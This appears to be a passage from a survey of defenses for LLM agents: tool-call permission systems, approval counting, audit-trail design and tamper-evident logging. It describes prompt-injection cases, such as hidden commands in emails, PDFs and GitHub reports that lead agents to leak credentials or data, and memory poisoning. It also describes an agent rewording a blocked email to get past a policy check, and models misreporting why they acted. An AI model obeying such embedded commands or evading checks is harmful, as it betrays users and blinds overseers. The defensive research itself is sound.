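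The labels also suited the test unusually well, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the suite used it. No attack could therefore come from a source labeled as trusted. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a developer would label a real company's data correctly.

The forged account number from earlier sections could get past the tested payment policy if the planner passed it on in a variable, because that policy checked only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. The strict policy would block this payment, but it would also block payment of a legitimate bill.

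### Permission rules for tools and arguments

A label shows where data came from but not whether the task requires a particular tool call. For example, an assistant that only has to summarize unread emails doesn't need to send any. The remedy, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. Common software does this only in part. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which could restrict the tools available to an assistant, but none of which checked the arguments of individual calls by default.

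*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the harness checks every tool call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool with certain arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages to one recipient, with any text. The harness blocks any call that no rule allows.

Writing such a list by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the task goes on. That model can make mistakes or fall for an attack. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides logical questions, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* is a narrowing when

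*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Changes that narrow the assistant's permissions take effect automatically, while changes that expand them need approval. In the researchers' main example, the user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in a specific email.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email, by sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, to be posted to the user on Slack. The model proposes allowing three more tools: one to read emails, one to look up the user's Slack name and one to send Slack messages. This is an expansion, so it waits for approval.
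3. The lookup returns the name "alice". The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to alice, and this narrowing takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a command to forward the inbox to an outsider. The model may ignore it. If it proposes allowing the mail tool instead, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse.

Without approval, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and only 6 percent of policy updates needed approval. On another test suite, ASB, it lowered the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

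The solver can detect that a change adds permissions but can't determine whether the user wants them. The expansions in steps 2 and 4 both come from an email, but only the one in step 2 serves the task. A developer can set Progent to refuse every expansion, ask a person, or approve every expansion. Refusing them all would have stopped this task at step 2, and approving them all would make the guarantee useless in practice.

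*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a newer design in which the harness compares each call with a plan made once from the user's request and the list of tools. A reasoning model examines only the calls that depart from the plan, so routine calls take little time and compute to check.

### Permissions that expire after use

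A rule that allows a tool call usually lasts for the whole task and does not specify who may supply each argument. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) addresses both problems with a system called IntentCap. In the paper's example, a user wants tables extracted from two PDFs, saved as spreadsheets, and reported in a single new issue, or problem report, in a named GitHub repository. Text from the PDFs may go into the spreadsheets and perhaps into the body of the issue, but it must never determine which repository receives the issue.

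IntentCap issues a short-lived permission, called a lease, for each action. Each field of the lease has one permitted source:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the files, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a stored procedure for extracting tables, supply the steps.
- The tool's description supplies the form of the call.
- Results from tools supply observed values, such as the contents of a table.

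A language model proposes the lease, and ordinary code checks it. The proposal must point to where the repository's name appears in the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository, that name won't be in the request, so the code rejects the proposal. The same check would also catch a mistake, such as the model taking a table heading for the repository's name. The lease lets the assistant create one issue and then expires, so a later command cannot use it to create another.

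Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing test suites, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, the checker accepted 94 percent of the actions it should have refused, which is a strong argument for separating the sources. But a replay doesn't show what a live assistant would do after a refusal, and the researchers haven't yet tested adaptive attacks or measured how often attacks succeed in complete tasks or how much delay the system adds.

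When a user pastes in text from elsewhere, IntentCap's prototype treats the text's origin as unclear and does not let it fill fields such as the destination. This is safe, but it may prevent the assistant from writing to an address that the user pasted in for that purpose.

### Separating the cause of an action from permission for it

Many legitimate actions can't be specified in advance. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (August 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, where the assistant can learn the file's name only by searching. The search result might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. Outside content affects what the assistant does in both cases, but the file name fills a gap in the user's request, while the extra recipient adds to it.

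The paper's system, SARA, therefore keeps separate records of what suggested an action and what authorizes it. At the start, a model turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted effects, operations, recipients and fixed details. Another model reads each tool result without seeing the user's request and notes any action the text calls for, along with the arguments it suggests. A note does not mark the text as malicious, since a colleague's honest request would produce one too.

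After the first such note, every call with outside effects has to pass three tests:

- It stays within the user's contract.
- The objects it depends on come from earlier steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
- Each argument has support from the user's request, from those earlier steps or from a harmless default.

Another rule stops a value supplied by an attacker from becoming trusted just because it appears again. Suppose an email urges the assistant to send the report to Eve, and an ordinary contact search later returns Eve's address. The address is still not an acceptable recipient, because SARA recorded that it first arrived as part of a suggested action. Only the user's own request could authorize sending the report there.

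In tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at most 0.63 percent of attacks succeeded against SARA in any of the four settings. However, SARA cannot offer FIDES's kind of guarantee, because it relies on models to write the contract, detect suggested actions and judge the support for each call. The full review starts only if the model that reads tool results finds a suggested action. By the paper's definitions, a forged account number stated as fact does not suggest an action, so it would not start the review. ActGuard and AgentSentry have the same weakness.

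### Aegis, a gate in front of every tool

Aegis is a simpler system that a developer can add to an existing assistant with two lines of code. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, start from an assistant that has to summarize customer feedback. A command hidden in the feedback makes it request a database operation that would also delete a table called "audit_log". Software that merely records tool calls would note the request after the database had received it. Aegis holds every call until its checks are complete:

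1. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If an argument has more layers or too many pieces, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as malicious database commands or attempts to read password files.
3. It applies the developer's policies and returns one of three decisions: allow, block or pending.

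A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to review it, and the assistant does nothing in the meantime.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a collection that its developers assembled from published techniques. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. All six were database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common type of attack. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

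The delay is the most useful of these results because it is short enough for a harness to check every call. The perfect score is weaker evidence, since the collection was small and consisted of known kinds of attack. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed patterns may miss new variants and that Aegis cannot check calls that bypass its software. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Aegis study, likewise presents the figures as evidence that such a gate is practical, not that it makes an assistant safe.

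Unlike FIDES's labels, Aegis's patterns identify text that looks dangerous in itself. An email to the wrong person may contain nothing suspicious, so the patterns can miss it, and none of the three steps compares a call with what the user asked for.

### Why a harness must store and count approvals

Progent, Aegis and many other designs sometimes ask a person for approval. The harness then has to store the answer, and the conversation is a bad place for it. An email can contain a false claim that the user has approved a payment, and a model that looks for approvals in its prompt may act on that claim. When the harness condenses a long conversation, the summary may omit the approval or a condition attached to it. After a crash, the harness may return to a point in the conversation before the assistant made the payment, so the approval looks unused even though the money has gone. Shah and Kathrotia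 therefore recommend keeping approvals, and a count of how often the assistant has used each one, in a separate store that the assistant cannot change.

The count matters even when nobody is attacking. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who approves one $500 transfer. The harness issues a single-use token authorizing the transfer, and the bank sends the money. If the bank's reply gets lost, the assistant may conclude that the transfer failed and try again. The harness would reject the old token, but it might issue a new one for the same approval, and the user would pay twice.

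Assistants often repeat a request when they can't tell whether the first one succeeded. Researchers tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, leaving the outcome of each action uncertain. The assistants requested an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58 percent when the confirmation was lost and 46 percent when the tool took too long to respond.

Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the approval and not of the token:

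1. When the user confirms, the harness stores a record of the exact action, the confirmation and the number of permitted uses, *b*. A repeated request leads back to this record and does not create a new one.
2. Before making the payment, the harness marks one use as "prepared" in a single indivisible step and gives it a unique key. If two copies of the assistant try at the same moment, only one succeeds.
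3. The harness sends the payment to the bank with the key. When the bank confirms, the harness marks the use as "committed".
4. If no reply arrives, the harness tries again with the same key. The bank recognizes the key and returns the earlier result without paying again.

If *N* counts events belonging to one approval, the design ensures that

*N*(payments made) ≤ *N*(payments admitted) ≤ *N*(uses issued) ≤ *b*.

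The first inequality depends on the bank honoring the key. If the bank ignores it, the harness can still limit how many payments it admits, but the bank may pay twice after a retry.

In tests on 282 workflows, CapLease prevented every repeated use of an approval. A version that kept the same records on a central server, and gave the assistant no token with the details, also prevented every repeat, which shows that the protection comes from the stored count. Progent prevented none, because its rules determine whether a call is allowed but not how often. The additional steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

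The harness must also recognize when two differently worded calls would do the same thing. With rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent calls it missed fell from 13.9 to 0.9 percent. An approval also must not extend to a different action. Nian and colleagues describe an assistant that, after a policy blocks its email, changes the text and tries again. Under CapLease, the changed email counts as a different action and needs its own approval.

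These checks work only if the tools' initial permissions and descriptions are correct, just as FIDES depends on correct labels. When Xu and colleagues deliberately marked tools with outside effects as read-only, 97 percent of their 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action.

### Ending the task or returning the refusal

After blocking a call, the harness can end the task or return the refusal to the planner. It returned the refusal in the tests of FIDES, and Progent and SARA also return it.

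Ending the task is simpler to reason about because a planner under an attacker's influence can't then try another way to reach the same goal. But stopping halfway may leave the user with incomplete results, such as a booked flight without a hotel.

Returning the refusal to the assistant can help it complete the task safely, especially if the message explains the problem. Xu and colleagues tested different forms of refusal on 100 tasks under attack. Assistants safely completed 9 tasks without structured feedback, 37 when the refusal was structured, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to make a new plan. In a smaller set of 35 tasks, no form of refusal led to an unsafe action.

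The danger of continuing after a blocked call depends on whether code or a model performs the check. If code applies a fixed rule, it will block a forbidden call however often the call is repeated, and the attacker gains only if some harmful call satisfies the rule. If a model judges each call, every new attempt gives it another chance to make a mistake.

Each refusal also reveals something about the rules or the data behind them, which a hijacked planner can use to choose its next call. *Trident* counts such messages against a budget for this reason. A refusal should therefore state which requirement the call failed without repeating confidential data or the suspicious text.

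A harness can also combine the two responses by returning the first few refusals and then stopping the assistant. Yuan and colleagues built a version of this into Aegis, which can automatically withdraw an assistant's access after repeated violations.

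## What an audit trail must record

When Aegis withdraws an assistant's access, someone still has to find out what the assistant was doing and why, and ordinary logs may not help. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks an OpenClaw agent to summarize recent problem reports on GitHub. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them. It reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. Because the agent has the developer's permissions, the logs contain only a series of apparently legitimate tool calls. An investigator could see that the credentials had left the machine, but not that a stranger's report was the cause.

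### How an audit trail differs from other records

An audit trail must show someone who was not present what an assistant did and whether it had permission. Developers keep debugging logs to find faults in their own software, so these logs typically record prompts, tool names and errors. Nian and colleagues point out that such a log can omit who approved an action or what kind of data it involved.

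Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that a full list of events can show what happened without showing which events matter for a particular conclusion. Their system links each claim in an agent's final answer to the files, commands and tests that support it, so a reviewer can work backward from the claim.

Live monitoring lets software or a person intervene while the assistant is working, but it may leave no lasting record. Nian and colleagues reviewed AgentSpec and AGrail, two systems that check an agent's actions as it runs, and found that both keep the history only in temporary memory.

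The model's own explanation of why it acted is worth keeping, but only as evidence of what the model wrote. The model writes it from the same prompt that the attacker was able to add text to, so if Eve's email falsely says that Ana approved the forwarding, the model may repeat this as its reason. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and this can happen without any attack. Kim and colleagues similarly separate records from interpretation in LEDGER, which stores captured messages, tool calls and results unchanged and keeps them apart from the structure that a language model later builds on top of them.

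### Why the harness has to write the record

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* notes that the harness is a natural place for logging because an agent's actions pass through it. Harness code can record each mail tool call and its arguments, whether or not the model's output mentions the call. If the model kept the record, an embedded command could tell it to omit an entry or invent one. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness therefore writes each record and adds it to a store that the assistant cannot change.

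The harness must also determine where text came from without relying on the text itself. An attacker can write "Source: finance department" at the top of a web page, and a log that copied the line would record a false source. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study by Kekatos and colleagues in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

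The harness can record only what passes through it. LEDGER collects events from OpenAI's Codex through hooks, points where other software can capture an event, but hooks may miss some of the ways Codex uses tools. Kim and colleagues therefore also keep the full session transcript, and their software marks missing or unfamiliar entries instead of dropping them. Shah and Kathrotia list two problems they have not solved. An attacker may steer the assistant toward a channel that nobody logs, or flood the harness with events. Their design also assumes that the harness itself has not been compromised.

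### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues consider a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the message gave away confidential information. An auditor investigating the complaint needs to reach a verdict with five parts:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*).

Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, *r* is whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* is the protection that makes the record trustworthy. Each part depends on a different condition.

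| Condition | The auditor's question | Example of a log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | It lists a database query without the arguments or the result |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | It omits retries, approvals or handovers between agents |
| Checkable policies | Did the action comply? | It lacks a field that the policy depends on |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that made a call, but not the agent that assigned the task |
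| Trustworthy evidence | Can the auditor rely on the record? | Someone could have changed it without being detected |

A log can mention every action without giving enough detail to reconstruct any of them, so two measures apply to recoverable actions. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions. Suppose an assistant takes ten relevant actions, and an auditor needs the tool's name, arguments, result and time to reconstruct each one. A log that records only the tool name for each action has 100 percent coverage and 25 percent fidelity.

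To cover the whole run, an audit trail must record every phase, such as waiting for approval or retrying after a failure. The share of phases recorded can be misleading, since a log that misses one phase in ten might have lost a single step or a thousand. If the log contains no approval phase, a reader also can't tell whether approval was never given or just not recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that the harness may need to mark the start and end of every phase, but they regard this as an open problem.

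Several parties often share responsibility for an action. One agent may pass a task to another, which picks an outside developer's add-on, and the add-on then calls an online service. A log of the final call does not show who started the task. Aegis records which agent made each call and in which session, but only part of the chain that led to the call.

That chain is hard to reconstruct later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in the text each agent writes, so an auditor with the key can tell the agents' contributions apart. In their main tests, it assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. When they removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, compared with at most 4.2 percent for other methods. The method cannot show whether an action complied with a policy.

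Meeting the other four conditions does little good if someone can edit the record without anyone noticing. Hash chains and signatures make later changes detectable, but they cannot supply information that nobody recorded.

Nian and colleagues present the five conditions as a position, supported mainly by evidence from their own tools. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and they do not say what score a log needs on each measure to be good enough. The conditions are still useful for finding gaps, because a log can do well on most of them and fail on one.

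### How one missing field can make a policy undecidable

Suppose Ana's company allows the assistant to email outsiders only after the user has approved the message. The assistant's log records the tool, arguments, result and time of every call, but no approvals. It shows that the assistant emailed an outside supplier at 10:14. Ana may have approved the message at 10:13, or the harness may never have prompted her, so an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the assistant complied. Nian and colleagues call such a policy undecidable, written ⊥, and treat this outcome as separate from "comply" and "violate".

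They also state the point in general form. Let *F* be the set of fields that the policy requires, and *S* the set of steps whose records could help decide it, which here means the email and any approval. Let *F̂*(*s*) be the fields that the log preserves about step *s*. The policy is decidable only if

*F* ⊆ ⋃ *F̂*(*s*), with the union taken over all *s* in *S*.

If the approval field belongs to *F* but is missing from every step's record, the condition fails and the outcome is ⊥. Logging more events with the same fields does not change the outcome.

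Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definition of a required field. But it means that a developer should write the policies before choosing a log format. The approval field also has to be specific, because an entry that contains only "approved: yes" does not show which recipient or wording Ana approved.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The program caught most attack chains, but it also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs because the logs did not show whether a risky action had been approved.

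Recording more fields helps only with policies that code can check. Checking a rule against disclosing "information that could identify the customer" requires a judgment about meaning, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules to future research.

### Why refusals belong in the record

In the case of the leaked customer information, suppose the log shows only that the agent read customer records and then sent an email. This looks like routine work. Nian and colleagues imagine that the log has left out most of what happened:

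1. The agent tried to send a different email.
2. A policy check blocked it.
3. The agent reworded the email and tried again.
4. A person approved the new version.
5. The harness sent it.

Without steps 1 to 4, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was doing its job or had found a way around the policy. Even the full sequence is not enough, because the answer depends on what changed between the drafts. If the agent removed a customer's account number, the policy worked as intended. If it wrote the same number out in words, it evaded the check, and the person who approved the new draft may not have known about the earlier refusal. The record must therefore include both drafts, the rule that blocked the original, and the exact text that the person approved.

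Nian and colleagues argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, in response to the view that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them. A refusal can also reveal an attack that did no damage. If the harness blocks the email to Eve but keeps no record of doing so, Ana's company has no reason to investigate Eve's messages or to check whether other employees received them.

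Some refusals don't produce an entry of this kind. If a well-trained model reads Eve's email and ignores the command, it makes no tool call, so the harness has nothing to block. The audit trail will show that the assistant read the email, but not that it resisted an attack. To count such cases, the company would have to search the stored emails or use a screening model that flags them.

### What each record contains

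Shah and Kathrotia base their format on the movement of data. A harness moves data between the model's prompt, the history of the current session, long-term memory, and the outside environment of files, mailboxes and web pages. It writes a record whenever it does one of eight things: bring in something the assistant reads, assemble a prompt, condense the conversation, write to memory, merge memories, carry out an action, restore an earlier state, or delegate work to another agent. Each record has six groups of fields:

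1. **Event:** the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time, and a hash of the previous record, which is a short code calculated from its contents.
2. **Authority:** who acted, on whose behalf and with what permission, including any approval and how often the assistant has used it.
3. **Inputs:** an identifier, a hash and the integrity and confidentiality labels for each piece of data that went in.
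4. **Outputs:** the same details for what came out, with a pointer to any full text stored elsewhere.
5. **Checks:** which checks ran, whether code or a model performed them, what they found, and which of the user's limits were in force.
6. **State:** for actions and restorations, identifiers for the saved versions of the environment, conversation and memory, and for the model server's cache.

In the Project X example, suppose Ben's report is the top message in the mailbox and Eve's email leads the model to request a call that would send it to her. The harness blocks the call. Its record might look like this, with invented values:

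| Fields | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Action, refused; session 27, step 4; May 4, 2026, 09:31:07; hash of previous record: 7c1e… |
| Authority | Requested by the model on behalf of Ana; approval: none |
| Inputs | Ana's request (trusted, public); emails from Ben, Cara and Eve (untrusted; together readable only by Ana) |
| Outputs | Proposed email to Eve containing Ben's report (untrusted; readable only by Ana); full text stored as item 88; not sent |
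| Checks | Trusted origin: failed. Permitted readers: failed. Both run by code. Refusal returned to the planner |
| State | Mailbox version 310; conversation version 4; memory version 52; server session 613 |

This record narrows the search to four inputs, but it does not prove that Eve's email caused the call, because the harness cannot detect which input influenced the model. An investigator would have to open the stored emails and find the command. The investigator could then run the model again without the command to test whether it caused the call, much as AgentSentry does.

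The format also lists limits and duties because an assistant can do wrong by failing to act. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark in which coding agents neglected duties more often than they took forbidden actions. A log that records only actions will not show that the assistant skipped a required step.

Most records are small because the full text is stored elsewhere. In Shah and Kathrotia's implementation, records averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand. Screenshots take up far more space, and auditors need the originals because nobody can retrieve a screen once it has changed. The stored text may include private mail, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend encrypting it or restricting access.

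### Tracing a command into a later session

An embedded command may take effect long after the assistant first reads it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a five-step chain, shown here with invented details. Ana has told the assistant never to send price lists outside the company.

1. The assistant reads a long web page with an embedded command to send price lists to a certain address.
2. The page fills up the prompt, so the harness condenses the conversation. The summary leaves out Ana's rule.
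3. The assistant saves part of the page to long-term memory, including the command.
4. In a later session, the harness loads this memory into the prompt, and the assistant sends a price list to the address.
5. The harness restores the assistant's workspace to an earlier state. But the model's server keeps its cache, which holds the results of processing the old conversation, so the deleted text can still affect what the model does.

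An auditor starts with the record of the email in step 4, which lists the memory among its inputs. The record of the memory's creation leads back to the web page, which the harness labeled as untrusted when the assistant read it. The auditor can also compare the user's rules before and after step 2 to see where Ana's disappeared. The record of step 5 shows that the harness restored the files without starting a fresh cache. A log of tool calls would show a web page opened in one session and an email sent in another, with nothing to connect them.

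Researchers have observed the main links in this chain separately, but no benchmark has yet tested the whole chain. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved its instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites. In another, methods for condensing conversations kept an average of only 17 percent of users' constraints. In a third, leftover cache data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

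The trace fails if the company has deleted the session in which the assistant read the page, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping source text for as long as any memory based on it exists. Even then, some planted memories would be hard to trace. Microsoft found "Summarize with AI" buttons with links that filled in the user's message with a prompt to plant a memory. The record would trace such a memory to a message from the user, unless the harness had also noted that a link had filled it in.

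### A test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested their format on 240 runs of several steps each. Half were harmless and included approved actions, condensed conversations and successful restorations. The other half contained faults of six kinds, with 20 runs for each:

- an embedded command with a forged source
- a user's rule lost when the harness condensed the conversation
- a memory that lost the limits on its use when the harness merged it with others
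- an old approval reused after a restoration
- a restoration that left the server's cache in place
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

They compared the full format with a log of tool calls and with trace spans, which are timed records of each operation. The spans followed OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software.

| Type of log | Violations caught | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
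|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard trace spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checked by code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Checks of the full records caught 118 of the 120 violations. Checks by code alone caught 110 and missed only cases where a summary paraphrased the conversation and lost a rule. Detecting such a loss requires a model to compare meanings. Checks of the trace spans flagged 42 harmless runs because the spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so an approved action looked the same as an unauthorized one.

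Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see which mattered most for finding the faulty step. Removing the links between inputs and outputs reduced accuracy from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Accuracy fell to 65.0 percent without the authority and state fields, and to 83.3 percent without the comparisons of text before and after the harness rewrote it. Developers who cannot add everything at once might reasonably add the links early, although Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals.

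The comparison with ordinary logs is less convincing than the figures make it seem. Shah and Kathrotia built both the system and the faults, and several of the faults show up only in fields that their format has and the other logs lack. For example, a log of tool calls cannot reveal a stale cache if it records nothing about caches. The test shows that the format can expose the failures it was designed for, but it does not measure how often those failures occur or how many others the format would miss. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the format still needs testing with live models in real deployments.

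Other evidence suggests that investigators struggle with existing logs. On Who&When, a collection of failure logs from teams of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2 percent of cases.

### What the law and international guidance require

The EU AI Act requires much less detail. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. These must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

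For other high-risk systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 does not mention approvals or refused actions, so a company could arguably comply with a log that doesn't show whether it followed its own approval policy.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. An assistant that falls into neither group has no logging duty under Article 12.

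Once the rules apply, organizations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text that sets the same minimum for companies that provide the systems. Both articles allow for exceptions in other laws, especially those on personal data. Six months may be too short to trace a planted memory, which can remain in use for longer.

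Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 set out broader, legally non-binding expectations for agents. They want authorized people to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterward. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and results, and let users inspect what the agent did for them. Organizations that deploy agents should protect the logs against alteration and use them to trigger alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the agents' records consistent.

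The participants also want developers to log the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved material influenced its decisions. This log is the model's own account, so it can help investigators decide where to look, but the harness's records are better evidence of what the assistant read and did.

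## Protecting the audit trail from alteration

The harness's records are good evidence only if nobody has changed them. An administrator might change them to hide a mistake, or an outsider might do so to hide a break-in to the server. Developers cannot always prevent such changes, so they try to make the audit trail tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected.

### Hash chains

A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short code. A change of one letter gives a completely different code, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, the harness calculates a code for each record from the record and the previous code:

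*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*).

Here *rᵢ* is the record at position *i*, ‖ joins the two pieces end to end, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value.

Suppose Ana's assistant leaves three records, and someone later replaces the middle one to hide the refused email to Eve. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original code | Code recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
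| 1. Searched mailbox for Project X | 4b7e | 4b7e |
| 2. Refused email to Eve (edited to "Looked up Mia's address") | c219 | 5d30 |
| 3. Sent summary to Mia | 08fa | e7c4 |

If the editor changes only the text, a checker calculates the code 5d30 for record 2, finds c219 in the file and reports a break. The editor can store 5d30 instead, but then record 3 fails the check because its code depends on record 2's. The editor therefore replaces record 3's code too. The whole chain now verifies, because the formula contains no secret and anyone who can write to the file can redo the calculation.

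The change can be detected only if someone else kept a copy of the original last code, 08fa. Such a copy is called a checkpoint. It protects every record up to that point, but an intruder can still rewrite or cut off anything added later. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system with a chained log, acknowledges the same limit. Its checking program finds the first break in the chain, but it can't detect that a privileged user has rewritten the entire table unless operators have stored the latest code elsewhere.

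### Signatures, Merkle trees and anchors

The logger can digitally sign records with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. An intruder who can edit the file but lacks the private key cannot produce a validly signed replacement. Whoever holds the key still can, so a company's signature on its own log does little to reassure someone who distrusts the company.

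An intruder who takes over the logging machine may also find the secret key that authenticates its records. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this in 1997 with a property they called forward integrity. The logger authenticates each record with the current key, derives the next key from it with an irreversible calculation, and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon can forge entries from then on, but does not have the keys that protected the morning's entries.

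Checking a single record in a hash chain requires all the later records up to the checkpoint. A Merkle tree avoids this. The logger hashes the records, then hashes the codes in pairs, and continues until one code, the root, remains. For four records with codes *a₁* to *a₄*, the root is

H(H(*a₁* ‖ *a₂*) ‖ H(*a₃* ‖ *a₄*)).

To prove that record 2 belongs to the tree, a company has to show an auditor only that record, *a₁*, and H(*a₃* ‖ *a₄*). The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the checkpoint. In a tree of *N* records, a proof needs about log₂ *N* codes, or ten for 1,024 records. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to use such trees for a growing log, so that an auditor can also check efficiently that today's log extends yesterday's without changing the earlier records.

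Anchoring means depositing a checkpoint with someone the operator does not control. This could be a timestamping service, which signs the code together with the time; a public log like those that list website certificates; or a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that anchoring matters because an append-only log inside the operator's own domain may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. An anchor proves that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the record was accurate.

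### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of an audit trail on a four-level scale. The last column adds what each level still allows.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | No way to verify entries | Anyone with write access can change them unnoticed |
| 1. Append-only | The storage does not allow entries to be deleted or reordered | No code links the entries, so a change to one may go unnoticed |
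| 2. Hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the later links | Someone can recalculate the whole chain |
| 3. Signed | Outsiders can verify entries or batches of entries | The holder of the key can rewrite and sign again |

The scale has no level for anchoring. A company that signs its own log and keeps every copy would reach the top level but could still replace the log with another. Most agent systems lack more basic protections. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

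### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods in a working prototype and measured what each adds. The recorder handles every tool call as follows:

1. It writes a structured event in a format that always produces the same bytes for the same content, so that harmless differences in layout cannot change the hash.
2. It stores the full content separately, encrypted if the operator wishes, and puts only a hash of it and some basic details in the log.
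3. It links each log entry to the one before.
4. After a batch of events, normally 100, it builds a Merkle tree with root *Mₜ* and calculates *Rₜ* = H(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*), which ties the batch to all earlier ones.
5. It publishes *Rₜ*, which takes up 32 bytes, on a blockchain. None of the log's content leaves the company.

The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events in four ways, each at ten positions. They edited events, deleted them, swapped their order, and created a fork, a second version of the history that could be shown to a different auditor. The table shows how often the checks detected the tampering.

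| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

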